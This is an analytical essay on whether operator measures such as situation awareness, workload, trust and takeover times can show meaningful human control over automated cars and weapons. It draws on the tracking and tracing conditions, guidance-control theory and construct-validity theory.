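# Operator measures as evidence of meaningful human control: what situation awareness, workload, trust and intervention scores show

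## Meaningful human control, four operator measures and construct validity

People have meaningful human control over an automated system when they remain in control of its behaviour and responsible for it, even if they do not operate the system. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to automated cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring software. Evaluators of such systems often measure something narrower, the state and actions of the person who runs or supervises the system. Whether those measurements can support a claim about control depends on what control requires and on what makes a score a valid measure.

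*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that keeps its lane, sets its speed and reacts to pedestrians by itself. It can normally complete a whole trip without help, which its manufacturer stresses in its marketing. The driver may let go of the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when the car flashes a message and sounds a loud signal. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. Suppose an evaluator observes an attentive driver in this car and reports good situation awareness, moderate workload, high trust and quick takeovers.

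Suppose also that the car habitually passes cyclists with less room than the law requires. The driver sees each cyclist, expects the car to get past, feels no strain and does not intervene. All four results can be good even though the car's behaviour does not respond to a reason that should govern it. If the car later hits a cyclist, the four results do not show who understood beforehand how it judges distances, or who had accepted responsibility for that. The driver may not have understood it, having learned about the car mainly from advertising.

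### The responsibility gap and the demand for control

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm and nobody meets the ordinary conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. The person operating the system did not choose the harmful action and perhaps could not have foreseen it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a system that learns from data can behave in new ways, and that even its programmers may find its decisions hard to explain or predict. Many people with different levels of understanding deal with the same system, so responsibility can spread until no one feels responsible.

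The debate over autonomous weapons made the problem politically important. Critics argued that weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention could not draw the distinctions that the laws of war demand, such as that between combatants and civilians; that it is wrong in principle to leave life and death to a machine; and that it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible after a war crime. The campaign group Article 36 summarized these worries in the principle that humans and not computers should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. But policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed account of what "meaningful human control" meant.

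In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give an account of meaningful human control. They first argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone can be present and able to intervene, yet have no influence on the most morally important parts of the process, or lack the information and options to use their influence well. Their example, taken from two earlier writers on weapons, is a person whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Taking over in response to an alarm can come close to this. Even a person whose deliberate actions make a real difference may not have meaningful control if they cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or do not understand what the system can do.

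Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions in place of presence, adapted from guidance control, a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The *tracking condition* requires the behaviour of the whole human-machine system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this with a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes. A car that tracks the right reasons slows for a child at the kerb but not for a picture of a child on a billboard. The reasons need not be the driver's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an automated car should follow the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them.

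The *tracing condition* requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of the system and of their own role. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly when the crash happens, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. With automated systems, the person may be a designer or a commander instead of an operator, or there may be no such person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use to be the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, so that no one person has both the technical and the moral understanding required.

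Data about operators are still relevant. The same two philosophers call for social and psychological research into whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do what a driving system assigns to them. If a manufacturer names the driver as the responsible person, evidence that drivers cannot stay alert for an hour counts heavily against the arrangement. Showing that they can stay alert answers only that objection and does not establish the rest of the tracing condition.

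### The four operator measures

An operator measure is any score taken from the person who runs or supervises the system. Most of these measures come from research on supervisory control, in which a person plans and monitors the work of an automated system and takes back manual control when necessary.

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. To measure it in a driver, an evaluator records the driver's answers to questions about the traffic, or asks the driver or an observer to rate it. Designers use the results to find displays and routines that leave people unaware of what is happening, before these cause a mistake.

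*Workload* is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. Researchers usually ask the driver to rate their own effort, and sometimes also measure performance on a second task or a bodily signal such as heart rate. The measure helps designers decide how much one person can safely handle. A moderate score is desirable because both overload and idleness can harm performance.

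*Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will help them achieve their goals under uncertainty. Evaluators generally measure it with a questionnaire. Trusting a system is different from relying on it. A tired driver may rely on a car they distrust, and a driver who trusts the car may still watch it closely. Engineers care about trust because it affects whether and how people use a machine.

*Intervention measures* are counts, rates, times or quality scores for a person's takeovers, overrides, corrections or refusals. The car's log might record the seconds between the alarm and the driver's first steering movement, and how steadily the car then kept its lane. The underlying safety question is whether a human can act before the collision.

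In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) sort the available metrics into five classes: mission success, the automated platform's behaviour, human behaviour (including reaction times), the states that precede human behaviour (including situation awareness and mental workload), and collaboration between people and machines. The scheme aims to explain a team's performance and find improvements to its design. None of the classes covers responsibility or the reasons the system ought to respond to.

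They also reviewed large experiments from their own laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found that they had favoured popular metrics that were easy to collect, without a clear idea of which part of the system each one measured. They thought researchers generally did the same. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack similarly argues that nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. A score's good record in improving cockpits or consoles is therefore not evidence that it is valid for a new use. Someone who cites it in support of human control is using it as a proxy for something the evaluator has not measured.

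### What makes a score a measure of something

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the concept its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) made the idea standard. It concerns qualities such as anxiety or intelligence, for which no single observation is accepted as the definition.

In their example, a test correlates .50 with the amount that students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) As a prediction of sweating, that number needs no interpretation. Once somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, in which case the result should differ if a threat to the students' finances causes the sweating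 instead. The investigator then has to gather evidence that distinguishes between the interpretations. The same applies to takeover times. An evaluator may find that they predict collisions in a simulator, and that finding needs no interpretation. The claim that they measure control is an interpretation, and they may instead measure something else, such as quick reflexes.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a concept gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it with other concepts and, at some points, with things one can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them, with every step of the inference made public. Repeated failures count against the claim that the test measures the concept. Validity is also a matter of degree. If a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetical knowledge, and creativity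 is by definition independent of such knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores (the square of .40) is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation would apply to takeover times that correlated .40 with how fast drivers press a key when a light comes on, provided that the evaluator defines control as independent of reflexes.

Several kinds of evidence bear on such a claim, and the awareness score from the car can illustrate each.

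*Content evidence* concerns whether the items fairly sample the domain. A supervising driver needs to know about cyclists, signs and traffic behind the car, and also whether the automation is on and what it is about to do. Questions about the road alone leave out the automation, however good each question is.

*Criterion evidence* is a relation between the score and an independent outcome that people already care about. The evaluator could compare awareness scores with a driving instructor's judgement of the same trip, or with the number of hazards each driver misses over the next month. This evidence is only as good as the criterion, so agreement with an instructor who mostly notices posture is weak evidence that the scores measure awareness.

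*Convergent evidence* is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. For example, drivers who answer questions well when the simulator pauses should also look at the right places when an eye-tracker records their gaze. Campbell and Fiske (1959) stress in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the methods should be as independent as possible. Agreement between two similar questionnaires is mainly evidence of reliability.

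*Discriminant evidence* is the absence of strong relations between a measure and things that the concept implies it should differ from. Awareness scores that correlated strongly with general memory or with the driver's self-confidence would be suspect, because situation awareness ought to differ from both.

Campbell and Fiske recommend collecting convergent and discriminant evidence together, by measuring several traits with several methods and setting out all the correlations in one table. In one existing data set they examined, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The method of measurement mattered far more than the trait. The evaluator of the car may well give the driver a single questionnaire at the end of the trip, with scales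 for awareness, workload and trust. Because the three scales share a method, favourable results on all of them could reflect the driver's good mood that day.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treats all these kinds of evidence as part of construct validity and insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions that follow from it, not to the test itself. The same takeover time may be good evidence that a driver can reach the wheel before a crash but poor evidence that people control the car. Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the concept. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when a measure picks up things that do not belong to the concept, which can raise scores as well as lower them. In the driving case, the driver gets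 a good score for stepping in when the loud signal sounds, so the score is not evidence of skill in judging when to intervene.

Messick adds that the consequences of using a score are part of the inquiry. If a court accepted good awareness results as proof that the driver was in control, the driver might be blamed for distances that an engineer had set. On Messick's approach, one has to ask whether that harm comes from an accurate description of the driver or from a measure that left out most of what control involves.

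Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) offer a much simpler rival view of validity in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They think researchers should study how the attribute produces the score instead of how it relates to other attributes. A mercury thermometer easily meets this standard, since heat expands the mercury. For awareness scores, it is plausible that the driver answers correctly because they noticed the van and kept it in mind, but someone has to check this.

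### Measuring awareness and measuring control

Nearly everything so far concerns whether a score measures situation awareness well, which is a separate question from whether situation awareness measures control. An evaluator who showed fair content, sound criteria, agreement between methods and no contamination by memory could conclude that a driver was aware of the traffic, but would still have to show that this awareness is evidence of control.

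Even if awareness scores correlate with awareness, and awareness correlates with control, the evaluator also cannot conclude that the scores correlate with control. If both correlations were .70, which would be high for behavioural research, the correlation between the scores and control could be anywhere from −.02 to 1.00, so the two might be unrelated. (The limits are the product of the two correlations, .49, plus or minus the square root of (1 − .49)(1 − .49), which is .51.) Only data that include a measure of control itself could settle the question, and the evaluator does not have such data.

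Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people, which suits awareness, workload and trust. Control in the sense of tracking and tracing is not an attribute of the driver, because it also depends on the software, the traffic law, the training and the people at the manufacturer. Validity theory can still cover it, since Messick applies the theory to scores for groups, situations and objects as well as persons. But a score taken from one driver samples only one component of the control it is supposed to represent.

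The causal view strengthens the objection. If an overnight update reduces the room that the car leaves for cyclists, tracking gets worse. The driver still sees every cyclist and answers every question about them correctly, so the awareness score may not change. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, a score that stays the same while the attribute changes does not measure that attribute. Any influence may well run the other way, since a driver who notices the narrow gap and steers out makes the whole system respond to the cyclist's safety. Awareness would then be one of the causes of control, and measuring it would not measure control itself.

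A defender of operator measures could fairly reply that, on the broader view of Cronbach and Meehl, a contributing cause can have a place in the network and carry some evidential weight, particularly where the system depends on a human to catch its errors. The imagined car does depend on one, so very poor driver awareness would be strong grounds for doubting that anyone controls it. But this reply relies on a shared network, and people who use the word "control" do not all have the same one in mind. An engineer who means that somebody can stop the car in time will accept quick takeovers as evidence, while someone who means tracking and tracing will not, and more takeover statistics will not resolve their disagreement. Cronbach and Meehl held that public validation is impossible where users of a concept do not accept substantially the same network, and that whoever proposes a measure must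 spell out the theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

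## Stating tracking and tracing as conditions that evidence could refute

An operator score can support a claim of control only if some evidence could also count against that claim. The usual wording of tracking and tracing does not specify what that evidence would be. An evaluator told only that a car must respond to the relevant reasons could describe almost any behaviour as a response. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both conditions from the theory of guidance control, which is more exact.

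### Guidance control

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza refine an account of guidance control, the control they think a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are among the philosophers who deny that responsibility depends on the freedom to do otherwise. They examine the process that actually led to the action, which they call the mechanism, and how it would have worked if the reasons had been different. A person has guidance control when the mechanism is the person's own and responds to reasons in the right way.

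Responding to reasons involves receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn a recognised reason into a choice and an action. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and accept that this is a good reason to go out, which shows receptivity, but lack the reactivity needed to leave the house.

Fischer and Ravizza compare three degrees of responsiveness. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever there was sufficient reason to act otherwise, the person would recognise the reason and act on it. This standard is too demanding, because a student who goes to a party knowing that she ought to stay in and work fails it, and most people would still hold her responsible. A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the person would act otherwise for a sufficient reason. *A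 Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) shows that this standard is too lenient, using the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would recognise a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. She passes the weak test, although nobody could make sense of how she responds to prices.

Fischer and Ravizza adopt moderate responsiveness, which lies between the two. The person must recognise reasons, some of them moral, across a range of possible situations that form an understandable pattern, but needs to react to a reason to do otherwise in only one situation. They justify this lower standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many commentators have rejected this claim even for people. It is even less plausible for machines,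 since a car that brakes reliably for a lorry on a dry road may be unable to do so on ice.

Todd and Tognazzini also describe a man called Tony, who recognises people's pain as a reason not to slap them, except in the case of one person, whom he slaps to amuse a friend. Tony's mechanism seems to pass the moderate test, because he recognises reasons in nearly every other case and sometimes acts on them. But he could not have recognised the reason that applied to what he did, and Todd and Tognazzini conclude that he is not responsible for it. One could reply that his odd blind spot makes the whole pattern unintelligible, but then he would not be responsible for slapping anybody else either, which seems equally wrong. The most direct remedy is to require also that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present. A car that responds well to lorries, pedestrians and traffic lights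 but not to cyclists would fail this requirement when it meets a cyclist, despite its good general record.

The other half of guidance control is ownership, which requires a person to have taken responsibility for the mechanism behind their behaviour. To do so, they must believe, on appropriate evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen a random procedure and is still responsible for the result. Ownership fails when a person has been brainwashed or manipulated, even if the resulting behaviour responds well to reasons.

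### From one person to a human-machine system

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count devices, software, interfaces and other people as parts of the process through which humans act, so responsiveness becomes a property of the whole arrangement. They also describe responsiveness in terms borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

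Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-founded belief may not be knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Federer serve for the match against Nadal at Wimbledon, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain had interrupted play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's match too. The viewer's belief is true and well-founded, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For Nozick, a belief is knowledge only if it tracks the truth, meaning that the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false.

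To meet the requirement, a weapon system must respond both to the facts, such as whether children are present at a target, and to the moral reasons of the people who use it, changing its behaviour when those reasons change. This is stricter in one respect than moderate responsiveness, because one possible situation in which the system reacts correctly is not enough to show that its behaviour varies with the reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system meets the requirement perfectly and that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

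They add that tracking can depend on what people know. A fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high still tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. An evaluator who examined only the gauge would find no difference between the two cases.

When the theory was adapted to human-machine systems, the ownership condition changed more than the responsiveness condition. The original requires the person who acts to take responsibility for their own mechanism, while the adapted version allows someone else in the chain of design and use to take responsibility for the system.

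### Tracking as a counterfactual claim

We can now state the tracking condition as a claim about pairs of situations. If a fact gives the relevant people a reason for the system to behave in a certain way, then changing that fact while everything else in the surroundings stays the same would change the behaviour of the whole system as the reason requires.

Suppose the law requires cars to leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist but sets no distance for objects. An evaluator has the car from the previous section pass a cyclist near the kerb, and then a row of plastic cones in the same place, at the same speed and with the same light and oncoming traffic. If the car leaves 80 centimetres both times, it has not adjusted its distance for the cyclist as the law requires. This would count against tracking, whatever the driver saw or felt.

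The opposite failure is a change in behaviour when only something irrelevant has changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs in its training set had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect the snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its good results on ordinary photographs could not reveal this, because wolves and snow nearly always appeared together in them. Revealing it required a photograph that showed one without the other.

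The claim is refutable only if the evaluator fixes several things in advance, including the system's boundary and version. The driver is part of the system, so the evaluator should hold the road constant but leave the driver free to act. If the driver steers out in time for the cyclist but not for the cones, the system as a whole has responded, even if the software performed badly. The version must stay the same because Fischer and Ravizza compare situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates. A software update between the two passes would invalidate the comparison, and a week of driver training might too.

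Whether a failure refutes tracking also depends on the range of situations the claim covers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could stay under meaningful human control if planners gave such cars their own lanes. A failure with cyclists on a test track would then not refute tracking where people use the car. But a manufacturer could rescue any claim by shrinking the range after each failure, so the range has to be public beforehand.

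Finally, the evaluator needs a threshold and enough pairs to apply it. Suppose the standard allows the car to fail in 1 per cent of pairs and the evaluator runs 20 independent ones. A car that only just meets the standard would fail at least once about 18 per cent of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence against the claim. Three or more failures would count heavily against it, because such a car would fail that often only about once in a thousand series. Passing all 20 pairs is limited evidence for the claim, because a car that fails one pair in ten would still do so about 12 per cent of the time. Averages over different kinds of pair can also hide a blind spot like Tony's, so the standard has to apply to cyclists separately.

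### Whose reasons, and which kind

The example assumed that the law on passing distances was the relevant reason, but the driver may have had others, such as wanting to get home quickly. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) offer a way to arrange the possible reasons. They begin with a model from traffic psychology in which a driver plans the trip, manoeuvres through traffic and operates the steering and pedals. They suggest that, on this model, a system is under a person's control to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. They think this criterion is too weak, because a person could count as being in control merely by choosing the destination, without understanding how the car gets there.

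Their alternative is a scale that orders reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are simple and usually near in time to the behaviour, such as an intention to steer right now. Distal reasons are more general and usually further away, such as a plan to get home safely or, further still, the laws and norms of a society. Several reasons along the scale can explain the same action. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work tomorrow. Reasons are proximal or distal relative to one another, so a controller's intention that a vehicle on Mars avoid a crater would still be proximal even though the vehicle might respond some 14 minutes later.

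The scale also helps identify whose reasons they are. Drivers typically have the proximal reasons, while lawmakers and society at large contribute the distal ones through rules, road signs and infrastructure.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to the fatal crash of a Tesla Model S in 2016. The car was on Autopilot, which required the driver to remain alert, when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Tesla argued that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly. If only proximal reasons count, the car tracked them well. It would have slowed if the driver had braked, and it returned to manual control whenever he touched the wheel or pedals. But an old car with no automation would pass that test too. The driver also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to this more distal reason. It did not detect the lorry, and when the driver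 ignored its warnings it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control, if it makes the system respond better to the reasons that matter.

Reasons at different points of the scale can conflict, and then tracking is undefined until somebody ranks them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose, as an illustration, that a car follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Under this rule a driver, Lucy, may steer her own car through fog, but the car swerves when a wreck appears in her lane, because she also plans to get home safely. John arrives later and would rather not stop, but his car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to go home. They do not insist on this ranking. A society that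 cared more about drivers' freedom could choose another, and the same behaviour of John's car would then count as a failure of tracking. The most recent work on putting the idea into practice is a doctoral dissertation at Delft, Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds a deeper ambiguity that the scale does not remove. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, and on the account he uses, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Both kinds occur at every distance from the action, so this distinction differs from the one between proximal and distal reasons.

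Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons as intentions, plans and norms, and Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. Theories of guidance control are meant to explain why a drug addict with irresistible cravings is not in control. The addict acts on a desire for the drug and a belief about its effects, so the behaviour does respond to motivating reasons. But the addict cannot respond to normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of stopping. If tracking is plausible because of these theories, it has to concern normative reasons.

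The choice of reading determines whether the car that passes cyclists too closely satisfies tracking. On the motivating reading it does, because the driver wants to get past and believes the gap is wide enough, and the car does what the driver wants. On the normative reading it does not, because the danger to the cyclist and the legal distance both count against passing so closely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who makes an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. That conclusion fits the motivating reading and is hard to reconcile with the normative one.

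Veluwenkamp's case for normative reasons is strong, but it raises a problem. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are the same for everyone. If these theories are right, the operator and the designer have the same moral reasons, so we cannot tell which of them is in control from the fact that a car responds to those reasons. Supporters of meaningful human control could reject such theories, or return to motivating reasons and give up the support of theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to limit tracking to whether the system responds to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and to use tracing to assign responsibility.

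This last option also makes the conditions easier to test. An evaluator can measure distances to establish that the car ignores cyclists, and can investigate who is to blame separately. The result of a tracking test will still depend on a prior judgement about which reasons are relevant, and that judgement is open to dispute.

### Tracing as an existence claim

Tracing has a different logical form from tracking. For a given outcome, it requires at least one person who helped to design, program, deploy or operate the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

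Claims that something exists are easy to confirm and hard to refute. One suitable engineer would satisfy the tracing condition, but refuting it means examining everyone who could qualify. This is possible in principle because the chain of design and use is finite. The manufacturer's claim is much easier to refute if it has to name the responsible person in advance, because the evaluator then needs to examine only that person.

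A manufacturer might name the driver as the person who meets the tracing condition. A driver who cannot say how much room the car leaves for cyclists, or in what conditions it fails to detect them, lacks the required technical understanding. An engineer who knows all this but considers every accident the driver's responsibility lacks the required moral understanding. An independent researcher might have both kinds of understanding and still not qualify, because they had no part in designing or using the system.

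Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying a weapon. The list covers the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that battlespace, the need for closer supervision, how to switch it off at once, the security of its software and the training of those who monitor it. An evaluator could question a commander on each item. Consistently wrong answers would be evidence against tracing to that commander, even if official procedures made the commander responsible.

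The phrase "in the position to understand" makes the condition much easier to satisfy. A driver who has never opened the 300-page manual in the glove compartment is arguably in a position to understand the car. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes, and a driver who has not read the manual is less able to prevent them. A test of actual understanding fits that requirement better. An evaluator who prefers the weaker condition should at least show that an ordinary person in that role could acquire the knowledge in the time available.

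The same person must also meet both demands, which a scoring method can easily fail to check. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that rates each person on a six-point scale for operational control, involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and ability to understand their moral responsibility for it. The procedure takes the highest score anyone achieves on each aspect, and the lowest of these four is the final score. If a programmer scores 6 for understanding the system and 1 for understanding their responsibility, while a commander scores 2 and 6, the highest score on each of these aspects is 6. The final score can then also be 6 if the other two aspects reach that level, even though nobody has both kinds of understanding. Taking each person's lower score first, and then the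 higher of the two results, gives 2, and only this calculation matches the claim that such a person exists.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree. They leave open whether the people who satisfy tracing are also the people whose reasons the system tracks. A car could thus respond to a legislator's reasons while its accidents trace back to an engineer at the manufacturer.

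### Tracing an outcome and tracing blame

Philosophers of responsibility already used the word "tracing" in a narrower sense. They trace the drunk driver's blame to an earlier choice that driver made. In a human-machine system, tracing may instead lead to a different person, who may have met the ordinary conditions for responsibility throughout.

Tracking and tracing can also combine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system and ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let the pilot do their duty. A pilot who neglects this check and later cannot prevent a collision may be to blame because of the earlier neglect. If the pilot did check but had to depend on designers who misunderstood their own system, the designers may be responsible.

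Tracing blame to an earlier choice raises the problem of what the person could have foreseen, which Manuel Vargas pressed in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005). In one of his examples, a manager lays off employees cruelly because, as a teenager, he deliberately made himself a jerk to be popular. Many people would blame the manager. But the teenager could not reasonably have foreseen that his new character would one day lead him to treat employees like this, so his earlier choice seems unable to explain the blame. Vargas concluded that tracing accounts for fewer cases than philosophers had supposed.

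John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in "The Truth about Tracing" (2009) that Vargas had described the outcome in too much detail. It was enough that the teenager could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, even if he could not foresee those particular dismissals.

Their reply is convincing for the manager, but it leaves open how general a description may be, which matters a great deal for automated systems. Tracing would almost always fail if someone had to foresee that a car would hit a particular cyclist on a particular evening, because no engineer can do that. If it were enough to foresee that a car will sometimes make mistakes, tracing would almost always succeed. Evidence could not make a difference in either case. A useful test has to specify a type of failure and the conditions in which it occurs, for instance that the car leaves too little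 room for cyclists in low sun. The evaluator can then ask who knew or could have known about that failure.

### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues thought that tracking and tracing were still too abstract for engineers, and worked out four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the machine stays within it.
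- The humans and machines in the system have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, meaning roughly that their pictures of the situation and of each other fit together.
- The responsibility that a person carries is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

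The domain in the first property extends an idea from the car industry, where engineers list the roads, weather and traffic in which a vehicle can function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask where it ought to function. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but that does not make the use acceptable. Writing down this moral domain in advance fixes the range of situations, which is necessary for testing tracking. The third and fourth properties relate more directly to tracing.

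One of their examples is software for selecting job applicants. It analyses recorded interviews, relates facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity, and gives each candidate a score. The employer sets the pass mark but receives no explanation of how the software computes the scores. The employer therefore has authority over the outcome but little ability to control what produces it, so under the third property, holding the employer fully responsible for an unfair rejection would be disproportionate.

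Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, derived the four properties by reflecting together on the two conditions. They did not test whether systems with all four are under better control. Designers can use the list to decide where to look for faults, but a system could have a carefully written moral domain and still pass cyclists too closely within it.

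### A whole system and one person's run

Tracking covers the whole system and situations that mostly never happen, whereas an operator score describes one person during a trip that did happen.

In a hypothetical case, two cars with equally skilled drivers make the same trip, and each passes one cyclist with plenty of room. The first car detects the cyclist, while the second follows a worn lane marking that happens to lead away from the kerb at that spot. Both drivers see the cyclist, feel little strain, trust the car and do not intervene, so their scores for awareness, workload, trust and intervention are identical. On the next street, where the marking is missing, the second car would pass a cyclist too closely, and its driver would not intervene because they would expect the car to manage. Only the first car tracks the reason to protect cyclists, but no calculation based on the operator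 scores from that trip could distinguish the two.

Longer questionnaires or better eye-trackers would not help with this, because they would measure the same trip more precisely without showing what the system would do on another street. More trips might help if they included the right contrasts, and a simulator could supply those contrasts deliberately. Operator scores would be more informative in such a study, especially for a system that relies on its driver to notice what the software misses. If drivers detected cyclists and cones equally well but never steered out for either, that result would help explain why the whole system failed to respond.

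A situation awareness score describes the operator, but the person who satisfies the tracing condition may be an engineer who was never in the car. A poor score therefore refutes tracing only if the operator is the only person who could satisfy the condition and the lapse shows that they lack the understanding it requires. A distracted driver may still know what the car can do and who will be held responsible for an accident.

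## Finding out what existing evaluations take operator measures to show

Several research groups include information about operators in their proposals for evaluating meaningful human control. Drawing a conclusion about control from that information takes several inferences, and the proposals support some of these inferences much better than others.

### Writing out the chain of inference

Cronbach and Meehl wanted every step from a test score to its interpretation to be public. For operator measures, the steps usually run from a score to the operator's state, from that state to a lasting capacity, and from the capacity to tracking or tracing. Suppose an evaluator pauses a simulated trip 20 times, asks the driver one question about the traffic each time, gets 18 correct answers and reports that the car satisfies the tracing condition. Written out, the inference is:

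- *From score to state.* The driver answered 18 of 20 questions correctly, so the driver was aware of the traffic during the trip.
- *From state to capacity.* The driver was aware of the traffic, so the driver understands what the car can do and is able to supervise it.
- *From capacity to condition.* The driver understands the car and can supervise it, so at least one person has the technical and moral understanding that tracing requires.

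The inference to awareness is reasonable if the questions cover the trip fairly. The inference to capacity is weak, because a driver can know where every cyclist is without knowing how much room the car will leave them. The inference to tracing involves moral understanding, which the evaluator did not ask about.

The next task is to find out whether the publication supports each step with data, with an argument or not at all. A step is argued if the author gives a reason for it, and assumed if the author simply treats one thing as a sign of another. Doubts about the steps also accumulate. If each of the three steps had an 80 per cent chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones were, all three together would have about an even chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The claim may still be true if a step fails, since someone other than the driver might satisfy the tracing condition.

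### Counting what drivers have to do

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, tried to quantify how automation changes the driver's role. They combined the six levels of automation defined by the engineering body SAE International, from manual driving (level 0) to full automation (level 5), with three kinds of behaviour that Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983. Skill-based behaviour, such as steering, needs no conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, such as giving way at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour involves planning and weighing up a response to an unfamiliar situation.

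Their baseline was a newly licensed European driver. They extracted 128 skills from a harmonised standard for driving tests, 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and 65 knowledge-based behaviours from advanced driving courses, and estimated how many of each a driver would still need at each level of automation. At level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision, 114 skills and 250 rules remain. The knowledge-based behaviours rise to 81, because the driver also has to work with the automation. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. The counts can fall to 43 skills, 66 rules and 34 knowledge-based behaviours. But a driver who has to take over may need everything that manual driving requires, and unused skills deteriorate.

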